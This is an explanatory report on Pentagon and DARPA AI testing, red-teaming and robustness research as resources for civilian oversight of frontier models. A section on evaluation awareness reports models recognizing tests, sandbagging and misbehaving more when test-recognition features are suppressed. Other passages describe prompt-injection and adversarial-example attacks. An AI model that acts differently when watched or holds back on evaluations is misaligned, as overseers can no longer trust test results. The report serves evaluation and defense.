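# Pentagon AI testing and red-teaming as a resource for civilian oversight of frontier AI

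## Who tests AI in the Pentagon, and what civilian overseers need

The United States Department of Defense, or the Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025), has had an independent director overseeing its weapons tests since the 1980s. Since 2018 it has also built research programs, software tools and teams for testing artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, come mostly from commercial laboratories, and the non-military public bodies that examine them are young and small. These bodies carry out civilian oversight, which means they scrutinize AI developers and models on behalf of the public, whether or not they can compel anything. How much the Pentagon's testing capacity could help them depends on what they would borrow.

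Suppose a company tells a civilian agency that it will release a new model in four weeks, and that its own tests suggest the model can break into the software that runs power stations. The agency must judge the model before the release. Its engineers understand machine learning, but none has a security clearance, so they can't read what the intelligence services know about real attacks on power stations. The agency also has no sealed network where the model could safely attack a copy of a power station, and no staff who have ever planned such an attack. The Pentagon has both. What should the agency ask it for, and would that still work when the agency used it?

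The agency is hypothetical, but its tight budget is realistic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's civilian body for testing frontier models, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Kinds of testing

Engineers do developmental testing while they design a system, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. For example, engineers building a chatbot to help Army mechanics repair helicopters might ask it a few thousand maintenance questions, compare its answers with the manual and fix what goes wrong. If the contract required 95 correct answers in 100, this testing would show whether the chatbot met that requirement.

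In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the finished chatbot to repair helicopters in a hangar at night, with a weak connection and a fault they can only half describe. Testers record whether the helicopters leave in working order. A chatbot that did well on the engineers' questions can fail here, because tired people phrase things badly or believe a fluent wrong answer. Section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users. Under a companion section, 4171, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents cannot replace the initial operational test of a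 major weapon. A score on a set of questions, which is how most people first hear of a new AI model's abilities, would not meet the definition either.

Red-teaming requires authorized testers who try to make the chatbot fail by acting as adversaries or careless users. One tester might slip a doctored page into the manual the chatbot uses to answer questions, while another tries to persuade it to approve a shortcut that would cause an aircraft to crash. They can do this during developmental or operational testing. If they succeed, they have shown that a failure exists, but if they don't, they haven't ruled one out, because a more patient attacker may succeed later.

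Assurance, which the approving officer wants at the end, is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a stated use. The officer who clears the chatbot for helicopter repair signs a file with the test results, the known weaknesses and the limits on use. That file does not justify confidence in the same chatbot as an adviser on storing ammunition. This will matter a good deal for models that people can put to almost any use.

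### The office Congress created in 1983

The Pentagon did not always keep these kinds of testing apart. In 1971 David Packard, then deputy secretary of defense, had to decide what to do about testing, and the director he installed had charge of all of it, as Hutchison, a Pentagon official for developmental testing, recounts. Twelve years later Congress gave operational testing a home of its own. Its aim, according to POGO's *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, was to protect such tests from the pressure of the officials who buy weapons. (POGO is the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group.)

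POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* traces the new office to accounts of M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam and to the embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. Congress's auditors made a broader complaint in their June 1983 testimony, GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*. They said the Pentagon was fielding major weapons with little or no knowledge of how they performed. Testers were short of aerial targets and of equipment to simulate enemy electronic warfare, and the auditors worried that decision makers, under pressure from their programs, gave too little weight to the test results they had.

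Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that a senior Pentagon official could tell outsiders about doubts over the Pentagon's own weapons tests. The law took effect on November 1, 1983, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Army's Sergeant York gun was still in dispute in the summer of 1985, when the new director, John Krings, wrote to a congressional critic of the gun about the latest firing trials, which were meant to decide its future. He said the trials had run under limits that "were and still are significant", the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported.

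The operational test directorate gets its independence from statute. The President appoints the director from civilian life, the Senate confirms the appointment, and the President must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing a director. The director's staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. Until 1993 the law also required the director to report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally". Congress struck that sentence and a year later added a weaker one that lets the director take views straight to the secretary and the deputy secretary without anyone's consent. The director advises on developmental testing but has no other role in it.

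The statute requires the director to send the secretary, other senior Pentagon officials and Congress a report by January 31 each year on the past fiscal year's operational tests, including cases in which programs departed from their test plans and what the Pentagon is doing about them. The military services may comment, but missing the deadline for comments doesn't delay the report. If the director classifies the report, Congress must also get a version with no restrictions on circulation. In 2022 Congress extended that rule to "controlled unclassified" reports, a category that had allowed an unclassified document to be withheld from the public. The law requires the director to give the unrestricted version to Congress, not to publish it, but the directorate (DOT&E) describes the annual report as publicly releasable.

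The director also has influence because a major weapons program cannot move from its first small production run to full production until the director has reported on the tests and the defense committees of Congress have received the identical report. In it, the director must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat. The director has no veto, since the secretary can go ahead despite a damning report once Congress has it.

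The testing requirement is now weaker for AI than it sounds. In December 2025 Congress created an alternative path for software programs begun since then and for others that the secretary designates. Under the provision, which PolicyRisk reprints, these programs do not need a traditional initial operational test, and the director cannot insist on approving their test plans in advance. The director does get unrestricted access to their raw test data. This may suit software that changes every few weeks better than a single large trial would, but it replaces a requirement that programs must meet with a right to see their data. The change came seven months after the defense secretary cut the directorate's staff by more than half, according to POGO.

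### Four agencies and their powers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office since 2022, exists to speed the adoption of AI, in its own words, "from the boardroom to the battlefield". Its chatbot portal for staff, GenAI.mil, has passed a million users. The office tests models as part of putting them into use. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now names only two of its officials. The office can make a test a condition of a contract, but a company that dislikes the condition can forgo the sale.

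The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies to work on hard technical problems for a few years at a time. When a program on testing AI ends, its papers and code remain, along with people who know how to use them. DARPA does not regulate or certify products, and a developer that takes no DARPA money has no obligations to it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 brought it into frontier AI oversight by having its director decide which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes participation voluntary for developers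 and specifies that the relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

CAISI, the civilian body, is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It can advise, measure and, if it chooses, publish. It too has been renamed, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

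So none of the four has a general power to make a company hand over a model before release. The director of operational testing can demand records and send observers anywhere in the Pentagon, but these powers affect companies only because they want the Pentagon to keep buying from them. A laboratory about to release a model to the public is not waiting on a Pentagon purchase decision.

### Five things that might transfer

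The agency with four weeks to spare could ask the Pentagon for five distinct kinds of help. Testing methods include question sets, attack procedures and the software to run them. Staff are people who can use the methods and interpret the results, some of them with clearances. Facilities include sealed networks and rooms where people may handle secrets. Access to models means being able to run a model before its public release, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. Independence is the freedom to reach and report a finding that the developer or a superior would dislike.

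Methods look like the easiest resource to transfer, because people can copy them. CAISI already has one from an outside company, Scale AI, which worked with it to develop DualChem, a set of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning they could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran the questions on about 30 frontier models and found that they mostly answered even when they had recognized a question as dual-use. But a Scale executive said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely distributed tests, so testers must withhold the questions. A method of this kind becomes less useful as it spreads, so an agency that borrows it needs somewhere to keep it private. Having the questions also doesn't give the agency access to unreleased models.

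The Pentagon sponsors federally funded research centers, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes them as outside assessors under the executive order because they have the technical staff and secure buildings and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. She seems right about their financial independence from developers, which is a considerable advantage. Their independence from the Pentagon is less certain, because the Pentagon funds them. Even with staff and facilities, they would still need a developer, or an agency with an agreement, to give them access to the model.

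Conversely, a testing body can lose its independence while keeping its staff and access. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The testers would have the same skills and access to the same models as before, but critics fear that findings could now be softened to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the President will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

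Independence is also the hardest of the five to transfer. A tester from the operational test directorate could bring the civilian agency twenty years of judgment about how programs hide bad results, but not the directorate's legal protections. A statute gives the directorate the right to see every record, a direct line to the secretary and an annual report that no service can delay. Congress would have to write something similar for the civilian agency.

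### The buyer's question and the overseer's

Even if the agency had all five, it would use them to assess what harm a system could do to anyone, whereas a buyer would use them to assess whether the system serves the buyer's mission.

The helicopter chatbot might run on a commercial frontier model that a student, a hospital or a criminal gang can also rent. The Army's testers know who their users are and what those users need. They can count repaired helicopters, and the Army can decline to buy the chatbot if the results disappoint. A civilian overseer doesn't know who all the model's users are. She has to ask what the gang could do with it after a month of trying, and declining to buy it wouldn't protect anyone from the gang. The same ability can also be useful to the military and worrying to civilians, as when a model that quickly finds flaws in other people's software helps a military cyber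 unit but alarms anyone responsible for a water utility.

The operational testing statute serves the Pentagon as a buyer. The director gives an opinion on whether a system is fit for combat and must promptly report any safety concern found in testing to the program's manager. That makes sense for a weapon that only soldiers will handle. Car safety testing, which the Associated Press uses as a comparison, serves everybody on the road. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards.

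The distinction is not absolute. Under the June 2026 order, defense evaluators use a classified cyber benchmark to test what a model could do in the wrong hands, which is the overseer's question, but for only one kind of harm. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His objection applies with some force to anything a civilian agency might borrow from the Pentagon, since a cyber benchmark could miss that a model gives teenagers dangerous medical advice.

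## Test theory: what operational testing can measure in a general-purpose model

The Pentagon's rules for operational testing are public, so any civilian agency can copy the procedure. Three of the main documents took effect on December 9, 2024: a general instruction, a manual on planning tests and a manual on testing AI. Testers use them to find out whether equipment does a known job for known users. Nobody can list all the jobs or users of a frontier model, so an overseer who borrows the procedure has to work out which parts depend on such a list.

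### From mission to report

To test the Army's helicopter-repair chatbot, planners would start with the mission and the people. The Department of Defense's general instruction, *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), requires them to test a version that represents what they mean to field, with trained operators, in conditions like those of real operations, including extreme weather and enemy interference. For the chatbot, they might choose mechanics with one to ten years' experience, forty common faults, and a field hangar where someone is jamming the network.

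Next they decide what to measure. Effectiveness is whether the unit accomplishes its mission with the equipment, so they might count the helicopters that leave in working order within four hours. Suitability is whether the equipment is practical to use day after day. The Department of Defense's planning manual, *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), counts reliability, training, safety hazards, workload and users' trust as part of suitability. Planners must tie their measures to decisions, such as whether to field the chatbot, and identify the data each decision requires. They also judge how much independent testing the risk justifies. A simple tool whose earlier tests closely resembled real use needs less than a complicated one whose failure could kill people.

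Choosing the conditions takes some statistics. Suppose four things might affect the repairs: day or night, a strong or weak connection, a new or experienced mechanic, and a full or partial description of the fault from the mechanic. These make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. If the testers run each combination four times, in random order, they have 64 trials, half at night and half by day, with the other three factors balanced between the halves. They can therefore use all 64 trials to estimate the effect of darkness, and the same 64 to estimate the effect of each other factor. They can also detect interactions, such as a weak connection mattering only when the mechanic is new. Testers who varied one thing at a time from a standard daytime repair with an experienced mechanic would miss that.

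The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions, and ten conditions with two settings each make 1,024. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods in the Department of Defense's AI manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), avoids running them all by systematically covering interactions between conditions. For those ten conditions, six well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings at least once. The trials may reveal that some pair causes a failure, but they can't measure how often it does.

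Department of Defense rules also make it hard to drop awkward trials quietly. For programs on the director's oversight list, no operational test may start until the director has approved the plan, and the director must agree to any later changes. If the test leader can't reach the director's on-site staff in time, the leader may make a change without agreement but must inform the director as soon as possible. If the testers lose data that the plan called for, the test counts as incomplete unless the director waives the requirement.

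Say 60 of the 64 repairs succeed. The success rate is 94 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method whose range contains the true rate 95 times in 100, runs from about 85 to 98 percent. If all four failures happened at night, darkness might be the cause, but the same pattern would occur about 6 times in 100 if darkness made no difference. A careful report would include that probability and perhaps recommend more night trials. The test agency and the director's staff analyze the data separately before the director sends the independent report.

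### What the Pentagon added for AI, and what it left out

This procedure was developed for aircraft and other hardware. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a committee study for the Air Force, concludes that the division between developmental and operational testing worked well for 70 years but fails for AI. An aircraft passes developmental testing and then moves on to operational testing, whereas engineers have to keep retraining an AI model as conditions change, and the model will meet conditions absent from its training data. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI, and one speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The full study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), proposed new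 test designs that would keep the core principles of systems engineering.

The Department of Defense's AI manual followed a year later. (The general instruction calls it 5000.97, but the Pentagon issued it as 5000.101.) It contains precautions that any examiner of AI would want. Developers may see the ordinary test data, but testers must hold back an independent set that shares no examples with it and includes unfamiliar situations. Testers help shape the contract so that they can get the training data, the trained model and details of the developer's methods. They measure whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it goes wrong. After fielding, testers watch for drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's performance, and must test again when agreed criteria are met.

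The manual does not cover the helicopter chatbot, however, because its opening section excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The Pentagon committed to updating the manual once test procedures for these had matured. Frontier models are generative, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. The Army could still test the chatbot with mechanics in a hangar under the general instruction, but without a special manual. A civilian agency hoping to find a finished method for frontier models at the Pentagon should take the exclusion seriously, because it comes from the people with the most experience of operational tests.

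The Pentagon's developmental testers are in a similar position. They got their own guide, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, in February 2025. Their office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

CDAO's approach is more general. In May 2024 it announced four frameworks for planning tests of AI (CDAO 2024), which its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines briefly. Testers examine the model by itself, then how it works inside a larger system, how well it helps people make decisions, and how the whole system performs representative missions against realistic adversaries. A civilian agency could use the same division. For instance, it might find that a model gives accurate medical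 answers but that frightened patients leave out a key symptom. Even when CDAO's testers examine a model by itself, though, they choose what to measure with its system and mission in mind, so someone has to specify the mission.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers ask a model 299 times to write an attack on a power station, and it refuses every time. How often might it still comply? If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

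(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If testers see no failures in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. At any higher rate, they would have seen at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), so testers need 299 trials without a failure to claim a bound of 1 percent and 2,995 to claim 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many trials. If one trial fails, testers need 473 trials in total to claim the 1 percent bound.

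A 1 percent failure rate may be good enough for a repair manual, but an attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. A script can make that many attempts overnight. So even after 2,995 trials without a failure, testers can't exclude a failure rate at which a moderately persistent attacker would probably succeed.

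Testers could aim for a stronger claim, that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding even once. That requires a failure rate of at most about 0.005 percent per attempt, which takes about 58,400 clean trials to support. For any number of attempts, the same 5 percent limit requires about 58 clean trials per attempt. This may be practical when a trial is one automated question, but not when each trial takes a skilled person a day.

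The attacker also learns from each refusal, so his later attempts are likely to be better than his first. Random questions can't represent him, so testers need red-teaming as well. Mathematical guarantees of robustness, which DARPA has paid researchers to pursue, would make the counting unnecessary wherever researchers can obtain them. Sometimes the odds also favor the defender. If an attack needs 50 correct steps in a row and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, an attempt succeeds about once in 200.

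### Missions, samples and versions

All these figures depend on assumptions that are reasonable for a helicopter workshop. For a frontier model, the assumption of a defined mission is the easiest to fix. An overseer can't define everything that people will do with the model, but she can treat a particular misuse as the mission. For example, she might test whether someone with a year of computing experience could use the model to take control of a replica power station within eight hours. Effectiveness then means how well the model helps the attacker, and an experienced operational tester would find most of the planning familiar. The overseer has to repeat the exercise for every misuse she is worried about, and she learns nothing about the ones she hasn't thought of.

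Getting a representative sample is harder. The Army can draw its forty faults from maintenance records, but an unreleased model has no record of use. The developer may have logs from its previous model, but people will ask a more capable one for different things. Even a sample that matched ordinary use perfectly could miss rare, dangerous uses. If one conversation in 100,000 comes from a dangerous user, 2,995 conversations drawn at random have a 97 percent chance of including none from such users. The overseer needs to look for dangerous uses deliberately and then avoid presenting her failure rate as the rate for the public at large.

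The version matters because a developer can change a model's training, its hidden instructions, the filters around it or the tools it can use, and any of these changes may affect the result. The Pentagon expects some of these changes, and its general instruction directs testers to plan more frequent follow-on tests for systems that change quickly, including AI. But the Pentagon's program managers know when their contractor changes the product, while a civilian agency has to rely on the developer to tell it.

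Testers can easily lose independence between trials without noticing. Suppose a test has 3,000 questions, made up of 100 rewordings of each of 30 ideas. If the rewordings make no difference to the model, the testers have only 30 independent trials. Thirty clean trials give a bound of 9.5 percent, while 3,000 would have given 0.1 percent. Independence is also lost when one person runs dozens of trials using the same trick. A report that gives only the number of questions can make the evidence look nearly a hundred times stronger than it is.

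### When a model can tell a test from real use

A helicopter engine runs the same way whether or not anybody is testing it, but researchers now doubt that frontier models behave the same way in tests as in real use. They call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness", a term that implies nothing about consciousness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than that company's older ones. An earlier study by Needham and others, which Li and colleagues built on, reported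 scores of up to 0.95 for agentic tasks, in which a model works through a job with software tools. The test planned by the agency with the power station would be agentic, so a model might recognize it as a test.

These scores measure only whether a model can recognize a test when asked. A model that can do this might still behave no differently, and the evidence on whether recognition changes behavior is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that increasing or decreasing internal activity associated with test recognition changed how open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, behaved on safety tasks. The size and direction of the change varied between models. Sometimes a model complied more readily with a harmful request, apparently when nothing real seemed to be at stake. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

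*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments that differ on whether models' written remarks about being tested affect their behavior. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed such remarks in models' reasoning and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues did much the same with open-weight models and found small effects at most. Written remarks may also be a poor guide to evaluation awareness, since there are signs that models can learn about evaluations in training and behave more safely without ever mentioning a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) helps explain the differing results. In the open models it covers, detecting a test was only weakly related to acting differently because of it, although the detailed evidence on behavior comes from a single model.

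The evidence from commercial models is more worrying. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when researchers suppressed internal features of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Suppressing a feature may disturb other things too, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret, but its direction should worry testers. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 percent for recognizing a test and adjusting its responses. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17 percent, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning. If they are right, the problem will grow as models improve.

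Apollo Research, which examines models for deception and sabotage, declined in February 2026 to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. Citing an Anthropic document, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the assessor declined because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. Apollo was probably right to decline, since a clean result would have looked reassuring even if the model had behaved well only because it recognized the test.

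Suppose a model recognizes nine in ten tests as tests, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only about 300 of 2,995 trials without a failure provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials can bound its failure rate in real use.

The agency with the power station is partly protected from this problem, because it is measuring what the model can do for someone trying hard to make it attack. A model that recognizes the test spoils that measurement only if it holds back, which researchers call sandbagging, or finds a way to cheat because the setup is artificial. Recognition does more harm to tests of what a model does unprompted, such as whether it would sabotage its user's work.

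Testers can respond by making tests more realistic and measuring how often models still recognize them as tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did both for the British government's AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). They had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, looked for sabotage of safety research, and separately examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. Testers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research requests in *The Need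 for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is an evaluator and would use the access, but its request fits the evidence.

### The case for ordinary software testing

Some officials think AI evaluators exaggerate how new their difficulties are. Spring and Bawa make this argument in *AI Red Teaming*, written for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They point out that AI is software and that engineers have more than four decades of experience testing software. They therefore argue that AI evaluators should build on established methods and save their inventiveness for new tools and benchmarks.

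Spring and Bawa question the supposed differences between AI and ordinary software. Ordinary software also raises the safety concerns that evaluators treat as special to AI. Software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in 1986. Robustness to unfamiliar situations is an old problem too, since automatic brakes have to cope with unexpected pedestrians and slick roads. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable. The Therac-25 had a race condition, an error that appears only when operations happen in the wrong order and that is often hard to reproduce. In 2021 a flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, meant that changing a few bytes could give an attacker control of the machine. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for proving in advance how an arbitrary program will behave. The theorem is about proof, not chance, but it does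 count against the idea that ordinary software was ever fully predictable.

The examples are good, and the zero-failure formula applies to chatbots as well as brakes. But the Therac-25 had a known purpose, so its testers could compare the dose it delivered with the correct one. Engineers can also state how quickly a car must stop. No developer has written a specification of everything a frontier model can do, because developers discover many of its abilities by trying them, as outside testers do. Even when an ability is well known, the right response may depend on who is asking. An engineer at the power company and a member of a criminal gang could send identical requests, and only the engineer should get help.

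The officials Spring and Bawa accept that testing AI requires some adaptation, but not a drastically different approach. Their argument is the stronger one once somebody has written a requirement. An overseer can write her own, for example that the model must not enable an amateur to take control of the replica power station, and then use the usual methods to test the model against it. Those methods are less useful for deciding what else to require. The Pentagon's operational testers, who know them as well as anybody, still thought generative AI was different enough to leave out of their manual.

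### Four weeks at the power station

The agency from the opening example could plan its test much as the Pentagon does. It would first recruit realistic users, because a model that fails alone may succeed when a competent person corrects its mistakes. It might want both amateurs and professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. The Pentagon also used realistic users when it had clinicians probe medical chatbots.

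The agency would then choose its conditions, which again make 16 combinations: amateur or professional, two hours or eight, safeguards on or off, and ordinary or specialized software tools. With ten copies of the replica and 20 working days, it could run each combination 12 times, for 192 trials. It should write the plan down before anyone sees a result and require someone outside the test team to approve changes, so that neither the developer nor a tired tester can drop the combination that takes longest. It should also keep some attack scenarios secret, as the Pentagon's testers do with their independent data.

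If all 192 attacks failed, the agency could put the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1.5 percent, averaged over the 16 combinations. This assumes that the trials were independent and that the model did not deliberately underperform. The most worrying combination, professionals with eight hours, specialized tools and no safeguards, would have had only 12 trials. Even if all 12 attacks failed, the success rate for that combination could be up to 22 percent. The agency might do better to move trials there from the easy combinations. Its report should state both figures, along with how often the model could distinguish the exercise from a real attack. An official deciding whether to object to the release would find this harder to read than a pass mark, but it would show her that 12 trials can't rule out a substantial success rate.

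If the company changed the safeguards a week after release, the 96 trials with safeguards on would no longer describe the product. The agency would have to run them again, assuming the company told it about the change and still gave it access.

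## Laboratory research: DARPA's programs on robust and assured AI

The agency with the power station had to rerun 96 trials because a company changed its safeguards. It could have skipped them if someone had proved in advance how the changed model would behave. DARPA has funded research into such guarantees since 2017, first for vehicles that learn, then for models under attack, and now for the abilities of language models. The research has produced free software and considerable skill in breaking models, but its guarantees are narrower than the word "guarantee" suggests.

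### Assured Autonomy: vehicles that keep learning

In August 2017 DARPA launched Assured Autonomy, a program to make driverless cars and drones more predictable (DARPA, 2017). DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* explains that existing assurance methods assumed a system would stop learning once it entered service. That assumption is false for a drone that keeps learning. Engineers had also developed the safety standards mainly for machines with a person in control.

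The program's approach was "continual assurance", in which engineers make a provisional case for safety at design time, then monitor and update it while the system operates. For example, a driverless truck might use a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the edge of the road. Engineers might prove that the truck stays on the road as long as the estimate is within 20 centimeters of the true distance. They can't prove that the network will always be that accurate, so they add a monitor that compares the estimate with a second sensor and slows the truck when the two disagree.

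DARPA used military vehicles as its test problems. One contractor, the research institute SRI, received $2.02 million, according to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. Another, the software company Galois, worked on a verification framework for several kinds of vehicle, which Galois' *Assured Learning* describes. Other designers can find the resulting tools on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. The Pentagon's operational test directorate (DOT&E) posted a synopsis of the program, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), on its website in May of that year, so its testers knew of the work.

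It is harder to establish how much safer the vehicles became, because DARPA's program page lists aims and tools but no measured results. A later program suggests that the problem remains. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reported that in February 2026 DARPA launched CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning. According to the article, DARPA officials said that systems built around machine learning typically have weak assurance. An agency starting a new program has some reason to call the problem unsolved, but DARPA had by then been working on it for more than eight years.

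A civilian agency could still borrow the idea of a monitor. If a frontier model works as an agent, a monitor could stop it from contacting any computer outside its assignment. That condition is easy to check, but nobody has an equally simple one for bad medical advice. Because the agency doesn't operate the model, the developer would have to run the monitor and share the logs.

### GARD: adding an enemy

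The truck in the example faced bad weather and unfamiliar roads, but nobody was trying to fool it. DARPA (2019) introduced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) with the example of an altered stop sign that a person would still have read correctly, but that a self-driving car's model misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Such inputs are called adversarial examples, and finding one is a problem in optimization. Let *x* be the image, as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1. Let *y* be the correct label, *f* the model and *L* its error. The attacker looks for the change *d* that achieves

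max *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), with the size of *d* at most *e*

The limit *e* represents how much the attacker can change, for example before a person would notice.

A crude model shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's 150,000 values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. One stop sign scores 10. An attacker changes every value by 0.01, too little for most people to see, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change subtracts only 0.0001, but together they subtract 15, and the score falls to −5. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who has the model can calculate which direction raises the error for each value, much as developers calculate how to lower the error in training. The attacker takes a small step, recalculates and repeats, never changing any value by more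 than *e*.

Two years before GARD, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues at MIT measured how much adversarial attacks reduce a network's accuracy. They used small photographs in ten categories and let the attacker change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 95.2 percent to 3.5 percent. The researchers then trained a network on attacked photographs, a defense known as adversarial training. This network scored 45.8 percent under attack, but its accuracy on untouched photographs was 87.3 percent, nearly eight points below the ordinary network's.

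Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reports that DARPA saw researchers growing pessimistic, because effective defenses might be much harder to design than new attacks. Most defenses worked only against the particular attacks their designers had in mind. DARPA based its GARD program on the premise that a theory of why models are vulnerable would lead to defenses against broad categories of attack (DARPA, *GARD*). Intel and Georgia Tech led one team in a four-year effort. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the shared tools, which DARPA released to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021).

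Two of these tools work together: Armory, a testbed for running the same evaluation repeatedly and at scale, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking, defending and evaluating models. A tester might choose a scenario such as reading road signs, load a model, attack it with and without a defense, and record the accuracy each time. Another laboratory could then use the same settings to check the result. DARPA wanted realistic scenarios because common measures of robustness often had little to do with security. The researchers also released APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the physical world.

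Google contributed a set of "test dummies", practice defenses that each represent a common approach. Practicing on them matters because a failed attack proves little if it ignored the defense. For example, if a developer blurs every image before it reaches the model, an attack designed for sharp images may fail, and the developer reports an excellent score. An attacker who knows about the blur and accounts for it may still succeed. A civilian agency should insist on this kind of test, called an adaptive attack, whenever a developer claims that a safeguard works.

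Publishing such tools also helps attackers. MeriTalk reported that Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, defended publishing them by comparing the field with cryptography, which improved because people were free to try to break its methods. The comparison seems fair for attack procedures, which produce new inputs for each model, unlike a published set of questions. DARPA has since continued to fund red-teaming through its SABER program on military AI.

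### What a certificate covers

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper bound on its robustness. In the MIT experiment, a better attack might have pushed the 45.8 percent lower. A mathematical certificate gives a lower bound, because it guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented.

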